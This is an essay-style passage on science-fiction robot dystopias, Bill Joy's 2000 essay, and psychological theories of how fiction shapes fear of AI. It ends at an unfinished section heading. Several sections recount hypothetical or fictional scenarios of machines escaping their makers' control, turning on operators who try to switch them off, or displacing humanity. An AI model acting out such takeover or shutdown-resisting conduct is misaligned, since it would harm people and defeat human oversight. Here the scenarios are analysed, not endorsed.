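# Robot dystopias in science fiction, public fear of AI, and the concern of technologists

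## Bill Joy's question about the Borg

A robotic dystopia is a story in which machines, or humans merged with machines, destroy, rule or absorb humanity. Science fiction has many such stories, but they may not change how people judge real machines. In 2000 the American computer scientist Bill Joy, who had known such stories for years, asked why they had never worried him or, apparently, anyone else.

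The answer depends on which people are meant and what they are supposed to have worried about. AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) systems cause large-scale harm, up to human extinction. Pollsters sometimes ask about much narrower concerns, such as job loss, and a person who fears losing a job has not expressed a view on extinction. A technologist is a person who researches, designs or builds computing technology. This includes AI researchers and company founders, as well as people like Joy, who worked on operating systems and microprocessors and did not think of himself as building intelligent machines.

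### How Joy came to worry

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, a long essay in the April issue of the magazine Wired, Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) could endanger the human species. Joy was co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems and had co-chaired a presidential commission on the future of information technology research. By July, Karin (2000), the director of an American supercomputing partnership, had remarked on the buzz around the article.

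Joy dated his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar during a technology conference. Kurzweil was arguing with the philosopher John Searle that technical progress would accelerate and that humans would become robots or fuse with them. Searle replied that this could not happen because robots could not be conscious. Joy had heard such talk before, but this time it came from an inventor whose record he respected and who thought the change was near. Kurzweil gave him part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), a published panel discussion, Kurzweil recalled that critics had faulted his first book for paying too little attention to the dangers of technology, so he had made a point of covering them in the new one.

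The passage in the book that troubled Joy most supposes that computer scientists have built machines that do everything better than people can. If the machines make their own decisions, people let them decide more and more because the results are better, until society is too complex to run without them and switching them off would amount to suicide. This can happen without people choosing to hand over power or machines seizing it. If humans keep control, a tiny elite owns the machines and no longer needs everyone else's labour. The elite might kill the rest, bring down their birth rate, or look after them like domestic animals. Joy turned the page and found that the author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people over 17 years and gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. Joy thought Kaczynski's actions were criminally insane but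 saw some merit in his reasoning.

At about the same time, Joy found *Robot* (1999) by Hans Moravec, a leading roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec expected machines to reach human intelligence by 2040 and to surpass it by 2050. Joy quoted his argument from ecology. When a land bridge joined the Americas, the northern placental mammals displaced almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec argued that in a completely free market, robotic industries would likewise displace people, competing for matter, energy and space until humans could no longer afford to live. Taxes and other government coercion might hold this off, perhaps for a long while. Joy called this a textbook dystopia, but Moravec did not see it as one because he regarded the robots as children of human minds and wanted them to surpass humans.

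Joy built his own case from this reading. Robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines can copy themselves, whereas a bomb goes off only once. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, but the new technologies would require little beyond knowledge, which puts them within reach of small groups or individuals. He expected that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of his day, and that they might make an intelligent robot possible by then. He saw only a small step from there to a robot species. This is the weakest part of the argument, because Joy had a forecast only of computing power and took from Kurzweil and Moravec the belief that enough of it would produce intelligence.

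Joy proposed "relinquishment", meaning that humanity should give up developing the most dangerous technologies and limit the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He cited the United States' unilateral abandonment of biological weapons as a precedent. Kurzweil (2001), in *The 21st Century*, rejected relinquishment as unfeasible and "basically totalitarian", though on panels he often defended Joy's scenarios against people who thought them impossible.

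### The Borg

Star Trek is an American franchise of television series and films about the crews of starships. The Borg first appeared in May 1989, in an episode of *Star Trek: The Next Generation* that 10.3 million people watched. They are part flesh and part machine, and their minds form a single Collective. They travel in huge cube-shaped ships and announce themselves with the words "resistance is futile". They grow by capturing other species, taking over their knowledge and technology, and turning the captives into more Borg, which they call assimilation. *Star Trek 101*, a guide for newcomers by Erdmann and Block, describes how the Collective replaces "imperfect" body parts with artificial ones and leaves its members without free will. In the best-known Borg story, they assimilate the captain of the starship Enterprise and use his knowledge to destroy a fleet with a single cube.

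The Borg are a slightly awkward example of a robot disaster. Maurice Hurley, the writer who devised them, first imagined a race of insects with a shared mind, but the production could not afford the insects, so they became part machine. Joy introduced them accurately, as a hive of partly biological and partly robotic creatures, but later in the essay he called them run-amok robots and used them as an example of machines that escape the ethical constraints their creators imposed. The television series and films never show such creators or settle where the Borg came from. Their queen says only that they were once as flawed as humans and made themselves partly synthetic in pursuit of perfection.

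That history is much closer to Kurzweil's hope of merging with machines than to Moravec's robot industries. *The Borg as Contagious Collectivist Techno‐Totalitarian Transhumanists* (2016), a philosophy chapter, draws the same connection. According to the chapter, transhumanism, the project of enhancing human beings through technology, shares with the Borg the premise that thoughts, memories and personality are patterns in the brain which a machine could simulate or transmit. The chapter lists what people find frightening about the Borg, including their militarism, cruelty, collectivism and physical monstrousness. Kaczynski's scenario of gradual dependence contains none of these, so a viewer could fear the Borg without having an opinion about whether people will one day be unable to switch their computers off.

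### The question and seven explanations

Joy remembered the Borg while he was thinking about Kurzweil, Kaczynski and Moravec, and about Frank Herbert's *The White Plague*, a novel he had read almost twenty years earlier in which a molecular biologist releases a plague out of revenge. He wrote that disasters like these were a staple of science fiction, and asked, "why hadn't I been more concerned about such robotic dystopias earlier?" He also asked why other people weren't more concerned. By his own account, he came to fear robots because of arguments in non-fiction books, not because of Star Trek, and remembered the stories afterwards.

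If anything, the fiction of Joy's youth gave him less reason to fear robots. As a boy he watched the original *Star Trek*, two decades before the Borg appeared. He liked it because ethical humans, not robots, dominated its future, and he adopted that vision as part of his own. He also read Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot*, whose machines obey three laws that forbid them to harm people.

The essay contains seven explanations for the lack of concern. Joy gave only the first as a direct answer to his question, and he called it only part of the answer. The other six come from passages about his career, his friends and the economy, and he never combined them into a theory.

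1. People had grown used to breakthroughs. The news brought some scientific advance almost every day, and Joy thought people had a bias towards treating each new thing as familiar and accepting it without question. They had therefore not come to terms with what made the new technologies a different kind of threat, above all their capacity to replicate.

2. The idea belonged to science fiction. Until he met Kurzweil, Joy had himself filed sentient robots under that heading. If the label works as he suggests, a popular story can make a danger less believable, because people come to think of it as something that happens in stories. The label also stuck to his own warning: six months after the essay appeared, Dixon (2000), in *Our Technological Future*, asked in his subtitle whether that future would be "Star Trek or Terminator?"

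3. The change would be gradual. Joy flew to Los Angeles to put his fears to Danny Hillis, co-founder of the supercomputer company Thinking Machines, whose knowledge of the sciences he respected more than anyone's. Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. He was speaking of humans merging with robots, and in Kurzweil's book he had already said that he would take a silicon body if it let him live to 200.

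4. Software was fragile and showed no sign of thought. Joy had spent twenty years trying to make computers reliable, and intelligent machines seemed very far off to him. This was a reasonable inference from the machines he knew. Moravec himself conceded in *Rise of the Robots*, an article of 1999, that computers were no match for humans at recognition and navigation. Once Joy had changed his mind about the timing, he drew the opposite lesson from the same experience: people who struggle to write dependable software should not expect the creation of a robot species to go to plan.

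5. Discovery is absorbing. Joy described nights spent programming at Berkeley, when the software seemed to be waiting inside the machine for him to release it. He thought that scientists and technologists in this "rapture" commonly fail to see the consequences of their inventions, and he pointed to the physicists who kept working on the atomic bomb after Germany's defeat.

6. Nobody profits from publicising dangers. Governments had developed nuclear, chemical and biological weapons largely in their own laboratories. Companies were developing the new technologies, for sale, under competitive pressure, and Joy judged the public discussion of the risks to be clearly inadequate.

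7. The warning was old hat. People who knew about the dangers told Joy that experts had written about all this already and that universities were full of bioethicists who studied it. Joy's objection was that knowing about a danger is no reason for not acting on it.

These explanations apply to different people. The fragility of software and the rapture of discovery can only explain why technologists are unconcerned, because ordinary Star Trek viewers do not design microprocessors. Habituation could affect anyone. The lack of profit explains why companies keep quiet, but their engineers may still be frightened. Joy suspected that the colleagues who dismissed his worries were frightened too, and wrote that he did not know where they hid their fear.

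They also describe quite different states of mind. The younger Joy was calm because he did not expect intelligent robots, at least not within any period that mattered to him. Hillis took the prospect seriously but was calm because he did not think it would be bad, so better evidence that it was coming would presumably not have worried him. Judging whether something is likely is separate from judging whether it would be bad, and by 1999 Joy and Moravec agreed on much of the forecast but disagreed about whether to dread it.

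### Two claims inside the question

Joy's question is puzzling only if frightening stories normally make people afraid of the real thing. Otherwise, it isn't odd that people enjoy the Borg without worrying afterward. So the first claim is that stories shape how the public sees the danger of AI. Joy never argued for this claim, and his observation that other people were not concerned either is, if anything, evidence against it. He did think the public could be alarmed, since he noted its unease about genetically modified food.

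The second claim is that technologists remained unconcerned. Joy had better grounds for this claim because he was describing himself and people he knew, but they were a small and unusual sample. His essay also contains exceptions. Kurzweil had discussed the dangers in his book, and Eric Drexler, who popularised nanotechnology, had founded an institute in the late 1980s to prepare society for it. Joy had told a conference in 1989 that scientists could not just do their science and ignore the ethical issues.

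Both are empirical claims, and either may be false. Either may also have been true in 2000 but no longer be true, because the machines have changed and different people now build them. The claims are also independent of each other. Stories could frighten the public without worrying engineers, and engineers could worry for reasons unrelated to stories.

No single kind of evidence can settle both questions. Psychological theory can explain how a story might change a belief, but not establish that one has. Scholars can analyse films and novels to find out which dangers audiences have encountered, though not what audiences made of them. Pollsters can measure how many people are afraid and whether those who watch more science fiction are more afraid, but fear may also affect which films people choose. Experimenters avoid that problem by assigning stories at random. However, they usually measure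 the effect of one short exposure, which is very different from watching Star Trek every Thursday night as a child. Historical cases cover decades and real decisions, but involve many causes at once. Technologists' published statements record what they were willing to say under their own names. Surveys can also capture opinions they kept to themselves, if the people who reply resemble those who do not.

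## How a story could change what people believe about a real danger

Joy's puzzle about the Borg depends on the assumption that frightening stories make people afraid of the real thing. Psychologists and media researchers have described several ways this could happen. But some of their theories imply that a story about a terrible machine could instead leave its audience calmer, or even eager to have the machine. Almost none of this work began with robots, so applying it to them takes some guesswork.

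### Years of viewing

Cultivation is the theory that long exposure to media portrayals moves people's picture of the world towards those portrayals. George Gerbner and Larry Gross set it out in *Living with Television* (1976), with violence as their main case. Television drama repeats the same patterns across many programmes, and someone who watches for hours every day sees far more crime on the screen than in the street. Over the years, these images become a large part of what the viewer knows about crime, and the world comes to seem more violent than it is, even if no single programme persuades them of this. The theory predicts that heavy viewers hold beliefs closer to the television picture than otherwise similar people who watch little.

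This original form concerns television as a whole, so it implies little about robots, because a person can watch a lot of television without seeing one. Later researchers, beginning with Robert Hawkins and Suzanne Pingree in 1980, argued that each genre has its own patterns and so should have its own effects. If so, people who watch a lot of science fiction should come to see machines as science fiction portrays them.

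Whether science fiction makes regular viewers more afraid of AI depends on the portrayals they see. A regular viewer of *Star Trek: The Next Generation* saw the Borg in a handful of episodes, but saw Data, a kind and loyal android officer, nearly every week. Researchers therefore can't use cultivation theory to predict whether the genre raises or lowers fear until they have counted its friendly and threatening portrayals. They would then need surveys to find out whether viewers' beliefs match those portrayals.

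### One absorbing story

Cultivation takes years, but a single gripping story might be enough to change what a reader believes. *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) defines transportation as a state of absorption in which a reader's attention, feelings and mental images all focus on the events of a story. Green and Brock took the metaphor from the psychologist Richard Gerrig, who compared a reader to a traveller who loses touch with home and comes back somewhat changed.

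An absorbed reader has less access to facts that contradict the story. Green and Brock suggested three reasons why beliefs could then change. The reader argues less with what the story implies. The events also feel more like direct experience, which strongly shapes attitudes. Finally, the reader comes to care about the characters, so their experiences and opinions influence the reader more. Green and Brock also drew on Daniel Gilbert's theory that people believe what they read by default and have to make an effort to disbelieve it. Someone absorbed in a story is unlikely to make that effort.

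They tested the idea on students. In the main story, which they adapted from a non-fiction bestseller, a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death at a shopping mall. Readers rated their absorption on 15 items, such as how easily they could picture the events and whether their minds had wandered. In the first experiment, with 97 students, the more absorbed readers thought that stabbings were more frequent. They also more strongly favored restricting psychiatric patients' freedom, though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The story did not state either conclusion. In another experiment, readers circled passages that seemed false, and the more absorbed ones circled fewer.

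Green and Brock found no sign that people were more absorbed in the story because they already thought malls were dangerous. They had recorded the beliefs of 50 students five to nine weeks earlier, and those beliefs did not predict absorption. Their last experiment, with 258 participants, is better evidence that absorption affects belief, because they changed the level of absorption themselves. Some participants read a story about a boy and his dog on an island of ice as they would read for pleasure. Others looked for words too hard for a fourth-grade pupil as they read, which made them less absorbed. Participants then rated their agreement with beliefs that the story implied, such as whether a person should die for a best friend, on a seven-point scale. Those who read normally averaged 4.86, and those who looked for hard words averaged 4.65. People who had read a different story, or none,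 averaged 4.50. The effect is real but small, and Green and Brock measured it in the same session as the reading.

Their most important finding for Joy's question is that knowing a story is made up apparently does little to stop it from changing readers' beliefs. They presented the same text to some readers as a newspaper report and to others as a short story, and the label made almost no difference to absorption or belief. The one exception was that, among readers of the mall story who remembered the label correctly, those who knew it was fiction unexpectedly thought violence was more common than those who had read it as news did. Among readers who forgot the label, the most common mistake was to remember the fiction as true.

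But stabbings happen in real life, unlike encounters with the Borg. In *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds* (2004), Green found that, among 152 students, those who thought a story more realistic were also more absorbed in it. If the same holds for science fiction, stories about the Borg will do little to change the beliefs of a viewer who finds them ridiculous.

Researchers have since revised the idea that absorbed readers leave the real world behind. In *Narrative Transportation*, a review of the field, Green and Appel (2024) write that absorption rises and falls, and that attention is most focused in suspenseful moments. In one study they cite, people who were more absorbed also thought more about themselves and the real world. Green and Appel add that when a story contradicts someone's own experience, that person may begin to read critically, which breaks the absorption.

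A programmer who has struggled with unreliable software, as Joy had, can draw on that experience to argue against a film about an all-powerful computer. Most of the audience has no such experience. Transportation theory therefore predicts that the film will worry programmers less than the public, at least as long as the programmers' own machines remain unreliable.

Absorption may also explain part of cultivation. Helena Bilandzic and Rick Busselle proposed in 2008 that viewers who become absorbed in a genre enjoy it and seek out more of it, so that many small effects accumulate. If so, researchers who measure how often people watch science fiction would also need to ask how immersed they felt.

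### Examples that come to mind

The availability heuristic, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1973, is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In their best-known demonstration, people wrongly judged that more English words begin with K than have K as their third letter, because words are easier to recall by their first letter. The shortcut usually works because common things are easy to recall, but so are vivid or recent ones.

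A film can influence this shortcut if people include fictional examples in their search. In *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner argued that this happens with AI. Few events in human history resemble the end of the world, and new technology caused even fewer of them, so experts and ordinary people alike turn to fiction. One of his examples is Ian Hogarth, co-author of an annual report on the state of AI, who referred to *Jurassic Park* in a newspaper essay warning about the race to build very powerful systems.

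Examples like this may not show the heuristic at work. Someone can mention a film to explain a danger without thinking the danger more likely because of the film. Hogarth may have formed his view first and looked for a familiar comparison afterwards, much as Joy remembered the Borg only after reading Kaczynski and Moravec. A better sign of availability would be a rise in people's estimates of a danger shortly after a popular film about it, followed by a decline as the memory faded. The heuristic could also reduce fear, because people who leave films out when they search their memory for examples will find no case of a machine destroying a civilisation and may conclude that the risk is negligible.

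Daniel and Musgrave (2017) argued more broadly, in *Synthetic experiences*, that audiences build a "synthetic experience" out of a story, which later affects their judgement in much the same way as memories or textbook knowledge do (extracts reprinted by the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money in *How Tom Clancy Novels Shaped American Foreign Policy*, 2018). They rejected the assumption that audiences keep the facts in a novel or film and discard the fiction. A synthetic experience can even displace facts, because events that have never happened seem natural inside a narrative.

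Daniel and Musgrave's main case is *Red Storm Rising*, Tom Clancy's novel about a conventional war between the United States and the Soviet Union in Europe. Senator Dan Quayle quoted it as proof that anti-satellite weapons were useful. A congressman who wanted support for American shipping said the novel probably had more impact than all the charts and graphs his side could assemble. President Reagan read it to prepare for the Reykjavik summit with Mikhail Gorbachev and recommended it to Margaret Thatcher for its picture of Soviet strategy. Daniel and Musgrave cite Griffin, who believed the novel gave Reagan some of his confidence to propose abolishing nuclear weapons, because it had helped persuade him that American conventional forces were strong enough without them.

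These episodes show that politicians found the novel useful. They are weaker evidence that it changed anyone's mind, because Quayle may have wanted anti-satellite weapons anyway. Daniel and Musgrave give stronger evidence from the television series *24*. They report that American officials were so worried about its influence on military interrogators that they unsuccessfully asked its producers to show torture failing.

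In *Popular Culture Matters* (2019), a symposium by Sabaratnam and colleagues, the foreign-policy scholar Valerie Hudson welcomed the theory but doubted that anyone could test it by looking for public admissions of influence and factual errors traceable to novels. People absorb contradictory stories, and it is unclear how a researcher would work out their combined effect. She also noted that decades of research had not settled whether violent media make viewers violent. Daniel and Musgrave replied by comparing popular culture to dark matter, which physicists cannot observe directly but have reason to think exists. The analogy is limited because physicists infer dark matter from the rotation of galaxies, which they can measure, while Daniel and Musgrave had conceded that any one text's influence would probably be slight in aggregate. They suggested experiments to set bounds on the size of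 the influence.

Hudson's objection about contradictory stories matters especially for robots. Someone who has seen both the Borg and Data has two synthetic experiences of thinking machines, and the theory does not predict which one they will draw on.

The kind of danger in a story may matter as well. Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studied how people rate hazards, found in the 1980s that the public's sense of risk depends on much more than the expected number of deaths. People saw hazards as riskier when they dreaded them, which usually meant that the hazards seemed uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal. The Borg fit that description, since they tell their victims that resistance is futile. Unfamiliar hazards, whose effects seemed new and hard to observe, also worried people, but each new film about hostile robots makes the idea less strange. Slovic's findings are compatible with a first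 robot film that alarms people and a twentieth that does not, which would fit Joy's suspicion that people had grown used to the subject.

### How a frightening story could reassure

The film scholar David Kirby introduced the term diegetic prototype for a technology that works inside a story ("diegetic" means belonging to the story's world). When an audience watches characters use the device as if it were ordinary, it comes to seem possible, and perhaps worth having. This can attract enthusiasm and money to people trying to build it. Kirby's examples include *Minority Report* (2002), with its gesture-controlled computers, and *The Lawnmower Man* (1992), a horror film that nonetheless contributed to the development of virtual reality.

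Kirby thought that even frightening portrayals could create excitement. One plausible reason is that audiences blame the harm on a villain or an accident in the plot, while the device itself works impressively throughout. For example, a viewer could dislike everything the Borg do and still want an implant.

The mechanism Kirby describes makes people think a technology is more likely to arrive and, separately, makes them more inclined to welcome it. If he is right, science fiction fans should expect intelligent machines sooner than other people do and mind them less. However, his evidence comes from technologies that were built, and a great many film technologies never have been. His cases therefore show that a menacing film can help a technology get developed, but not how often this happens.

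A story could also reduce fear by making the danger less believable. Suppose someone first meets the idea of a machine takeover in a film, and years later a scientist warns them about a real version of it. They think of the film, and the warning sounds like fiction before the scientist has finished explaining it. This is Joy's second explanation, discounting. H. G. Wells was already complaining in *The Extinction of Man* (1897) that if a storywriter put the sober possibility of human extinction into a tale, every reviewer in London would call it impossible.

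Drezner's essay contains a modern example. He was replying to the cryptographer Matthew Green, who had divided people worried about AI safety into those with potentially addressable concerns about biased content and those "who saw Terminator too many times". Green mentioned the second group's supposed viewing habits but not their arguments. Scientists can use the same label to separate their own field from speculation, a practice called boundary work.

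The psychological evidence for discounting is mixed. Green and Brock mention early work by Potts and Peterson which suggested that people store facts from a story separately from their knowledge of the world. But Gerrig and Deborah Prentice later found that readers do absorb general claims from stories, including false ones such as "mental illness is contagious". Viewers of *The Terminator* would then treat the computer's name and the date of the war as fiction, but may well come away with the idea that a military computer would turn on its makers. The experiments with fact and fiction labels also count against discounting, because readers hardly adjusted for the label. Those experiments used everyday events, though, such as a stabbing, which readers already know happen in real life, whereas film viewers know of robot uprisings only from fiction.

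### Good stories and likely events

Psychologists study how stories affect people's beliefs. Two writers on AI risk have asked how stories should affect those beliefs, and both concluded that people reason badly from fiction.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) described a "good-story bias" in *Existential Risks*. If films, television and novels shape people's sense of which futures are realistic, then exciting scenarios will seem more probable than they are, because writers choose them and audiences become familiar with them. Dull scenarios will seem far-fetched because nobody has seen them. Bostrom's example is humanity suddenly going extinct, with no warning and no successors. He thought this might be much more probable than an invasion of robot warriors that human heroes repel, but nobody would enjoy the film. Kaczynski's scenario of gradual dependence would also be hard to sell as a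 film.

To correct for good-story bias, Bostrom recommended believing the dramatic scenarios somewhat less and the boring ones somewhat more. He thought this might raise the estimated total probability of existential catastrophe, because so many of the neglected scenarios are boring. The bias is therefore a reason to doubt fears of AI that resemble a film, but not a reason to think fears of AI in general are exaggerated.

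Bostrom's argument depends on films shaping people's intuitions, which he did not claim to have shown. He described the psychology of risk as messy and its data on biases as ambiguous. His correction would also backfire for people who dismiss robot uprisings because they belong in films. They already give the danger too little weight, and the correction would lower it further. The right adjustment depends on whether films have led a person to overestimate the danger or to dismiss it.

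In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) described a related error. He had named it in a 2003 talk, according to *Generalization From Fictional Evidence* by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461. Yudkowsky wrote that more than half the time he brought up advanced AI, the first thing he heard was a reference to *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. People talked as though the events in these stories had happened on another planet much like Earth, and wondered whether history would repeat itself. He did not think they believed the films, since nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the *Terminator* series.

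Yudkowsky objects that the events in a story never happened. The author chose them to suit the story, and had to choose one sequence even when an honest forecaster would write "I don't know". Yudkowsky's example is the Borg. People who have watched a few Borg form a category, as they would after seeing a few zebras, and then expect anyone with a brain-computer interface to be cold and unfeeling, even though they have observed no real examples. Yudkowsky admitted making the same mistake. In an argument about whether such interfaces would make people more intelligent, he had indignantly defended a character in a Vernor Vinge novel by saying that the man had lost most of his hardware.

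He also thought that the damage begins before anyone weighs a scenario. He described a precise scenario such as *The Matrix*, one of an enormous number of possible futures, as a proposition of 100 bits, with starting odds of 1 to 2^100. Each bit of evidence doubles the odds, so 98 bits raise them to 1 to 4, and seven more raise them to 32 to 1. Nearly all the evidence is needed just to single out this future for consideration. Somebody who opens by asking whether AI will be like *The Matrix* has singled it out without that evidence. The question also turns the discussion into humans against robots, and away from how many different kinds of artificial mind are possible or how far the outcome depends on how people build the first ones.

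The logic seems right, but Yudkowsky's evidence that people commonly reason this way consists of his own conversations. A person who mentions *The Terminator* may just be looking for something to say.

### The arithmetic of plots

A plot usually requires several things to happen one after another. Imagine a film in which a government gives a computer network control of its weapons, the network begins to make its own plans, its operators try to switch it off, it attacks them, and the survivors fight its robots for years. Suppose, generously, that each of these five steps has an 80% chance of happening given the steps before it. The chance that they all happen is

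0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8^5 ≈ 0.33.

Each of the five steps is likely, but the whole plot has only about a one in three chance of happening. Adding a sixth step would almost certainly lower that chance and could not raise it. Yet the added step may well make the plot seem more likely to a viewer, because each new detail makes the film more vivid and its future easier to imagine.

It would be a mistake to conclude from this that the danger is remote. The film shows one route to disaster, and there may be others. Suppose there are ten independent routes to the same outcome, each with a 3% chance. Each of them is 97% likely not to happen, so the chance that at least one does is

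1 − 0.97^10 ≈ 0.26.

If a kind of disaster could happen by ten independent routes, each with a 3% chance, the total chance would be about 26%. Proving one route impossible would lower it only to about 24%. A film can therefore be far-fetched even if the kind of disaster it shows is fairly likely. The total would be only 3% if the ten routes were really one failure described in ten ways, and 30% if no two could happen together. These percentages are invented and imply nothing about the actual risk from AI.

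A story could still count as evidence if its existence depended on whether the danger was real. In the standard formula for updating a belief,

odds after = odds before × (chance of the story if the danger is real ÷ chance of the story if it is not).

Studios make films about murderous robots because people pay to see them, and they would do so whether or not real robots were going to be murderous. The films are therefore about equally likely to exist in either case, so their existence barely changes the odds that the danger is real. For the same reason, the existence of *The Terminator* is no argument against a danger that resembles it. Fiction by writers who know the subject is a partial exception. Yudkowsky allowed that a novel by Vinge might reflect Vinge's own forecast, but then the evidence is Vinge's opinion, which would be worth just as much in an essay.

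People may respond to it all the same, and the mechanisms predict different responses:

| Mechanism | When it should operate | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cultivation | After years of heavy viewing | Beliefs move towards the genre's usual picture of machines, friendly or hostile |
| Transportation | When a story is absorbing | Beliefs that the story implies grow stronger, even if people know it is fiction |
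| Availability heuristic | When a vivid story is fresh and real cases are few | The danger in the story seems more likely, then less so as memory fades |
| Synthetic experience | When people lack real experience | People treat events in the story as precedents |
| Dread and unfamiliarity | When a machine seems uncontrollable and new | Fear rises, but may fall as the idea becomes familiar |
| Good-story bias | When fiction shapes people's sense of what is realistic | Dramatic dangers seem too likely and dull ones too unlikely |
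| Diegetic prototype | When a device works on screen | People expect the technology and support it, even after a menacing story |
| Discounting | When people first meet a danger in fiction | Real warnings sound like fiction, and concern falls |

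## What films, novels and news reports say about dangerous machines

According to cultivation theory, regular viewers of science fiction will come to fear machines only if most of the machines they see are frightening. Films tend to portray AI as menacing, or at least as a mix of good and bad, but newspaper coverage was mostly hopeful for decades. The danger in the most famous film about AI is closer to the one researchers warn about than many of those researchers say.

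### Four hopes and four fears

Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 works, some fictional and some not, and sorted what people imagine about AI into four hopes. Each hope has a matching fear:

- Immortality and inhumanity: people hope that AI will let them live much longer, and fear losing their identity.
- Ease and obsolescence: people hope for a life free of work, and fear becoming redundant.
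- Gratification and alienation: people hope that AI will fulfil their desires, and fear that humans will no longer need each other.
- Dominance and uprising: people hope that AI will give them power over others, and fear that it will turn against them.

Each hope becomes a fear when people lose control of the machine. A robot army fulfils its owner's hopes while it obeys, but becomes an uprising if it stops. Dihal explained in a lecture that the hope and the fear are hard to separate because a machine would need humanlike qualities to do what people want, and those qualities would also let it choose not to.

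That explanation fits stories in which robots revolt better than stories in which they make people obsolete. In Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947), robots built to serve human welfare take over one task after another until people have nothing left to do. The story shows how machines could make people redundant by doing exactly what their makers asked.

The Borg fit one of the four pairs of hopes and fears well. Their victims lose their free will and separate minds, an extreme form of inhumanity, while the Borg's pursuit of perfection through machinery resembles the matching hope. Uprising fits them badly, because humans did not build the Borg and so have not lost control of them. To the crew of the Enterprise, the Borg are foreign invaders, and their victims at most suffer someone else's dominance.

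The scheme also separates the Borg from much of what alarmed Joy. Kaczynski's society that cannot switch off its computers and Moravec's robot industries that price people out of existence both describe obsolescence. Cave and Dihal cite Joy's essay and Kaczynski's manifesto as well as *The Terminator*. Joy wondered why the Borg had not worried him earlier, but his calm is less puzzling because their story is about a different fear from the one in Kaczynski's and Moravec's arguments.

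A classification like this does not show how common each fear is in fiction or whether audiences share it, though *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) used the eight hopes and fears in a British survey. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI Narratives* divides the subject differently, with chapters on slave revolts, parents and children, and mind uploading. Gabriel Recchia's chapter applies computational methods to AI narratives.

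The hopes may also belong to some people more than others. *Helen A'Loy and other tales of female automata* responds to Cave and Dihal with a gendered reading of their scheme. SocietyByte's *Threat, liberation and relationship* (2024), an article about AI in films, notes that films still show sexualised female AIs serving men, so the gratification is only the men's. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, the researcher Beth Singler said that young white men write most AI narratives for people like themselves, and that this directly influences AI researchers. If so, Joy's claim that stories had not moved technologists would need qualifying, but nobody can establish such an influence from the stories alone.

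### How threatening is fictional AI?

Researchers need a fair sample of stories to find out how common frightening machines are, and such a sample is hard to draw. Many older works contain intelligent machines but predate the term "artificial intelligence", so a search for the term misses them. For *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (2022), Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues held online discussions with 15 experts from an association of Japanese science fiction writers and critics. They chose seven, six critics and one writer, who together knew foreign and Japanese novels, comics and films. The project selected 115 fictional AI systems, using criteria that included diversity of intelligence.

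Osawa and colleagues then compared the systems on nine characteristics, using statistical methods that group similar cases and reduce many characteristics to a few dimensions. They found four groups: human-like characters, intelligent machines, helpers such as vehicles and equipment, and infrastructure. The main dimensions were how intelligent and how human a system was. In *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, Data would presumably count as a human-like character, while the ship's talking computer is closer to equipment. Viewers who remember only Data and the Borg overlook the computer, although it appears in almost every scene on the bridge.

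Osawa and colleagues chose their sample for variety, so it cannot show what share of fictional machines is dangerous. They also regard science fiction as a good indicator of how the public perceives technology, but the contents of the stories do not establish this.

Films usually portray AI negatively or ambivalently, and rarely neutrally, according to research reported by SocietyByte. A film with one loyal robot and one murderous one could count as ambivalent. According to the article, one of the main studies it describes covered only Western films, and other cultures may see robots very differently. Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025) used computational text analysis on 113 AI films from IMDb. They identified four representations of AI and found the films polarised by place, period and gender.

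Stuff's *What 70 years of AI on film can tell us* (2024) finds the fear of rebellion throughout the history of AI in film, but the setting changes with the times: the Cold War in the 1950s, then the space race, video games in the 1980s and the internet in the 1990s. Audiences could therefore see the same plot for decades without tiring of the setting, which complicates Joy's idea that people simply grew used to each new thing.

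Even a single book can be hard to classify. Joy remembered Asimov's *I, Robot* for its three protective laws, but Osawa and colleagues point out that most of its stories concern interactions between people and robots that nobody could predict from the laws alone. A researcher could reasonably label the book friendly because the robots obey safety rules, or worrying because the rules are not enough.

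Scholars have also tried to identify what AI narratives have in common. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, published a report on them in 2018, after four workshops in Cambridge and London. It traces the idea of intelligent machines back at least to Homer's *Iliad* and examines the limitations of today's prevalent narratives, both fiction and non-fiction. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites an argument by Cave and others that the prevalent narratives in the English-speaking West share "a tendency towards utopian or dystopian extremes". If so, heavy exposure to them might make some people enthusiastic and others fearful, while barely changing the average opinion.

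*Reflecting on the presence of science fiction robots in computing literature* (2019) analyses 121 mentions of fictional robots in research publications. Most were neutral or utopian, and philosophical papers mentioned such robots more often than technical ones did. This fits Joy's description of colleagues who knew the stories but were not alarmed by them. However, it is weak evidence of researchers' private opinions, since a paper on robot speech, for example, has little reason to discuss dangerous robots.

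### Thirty years of the New York Times

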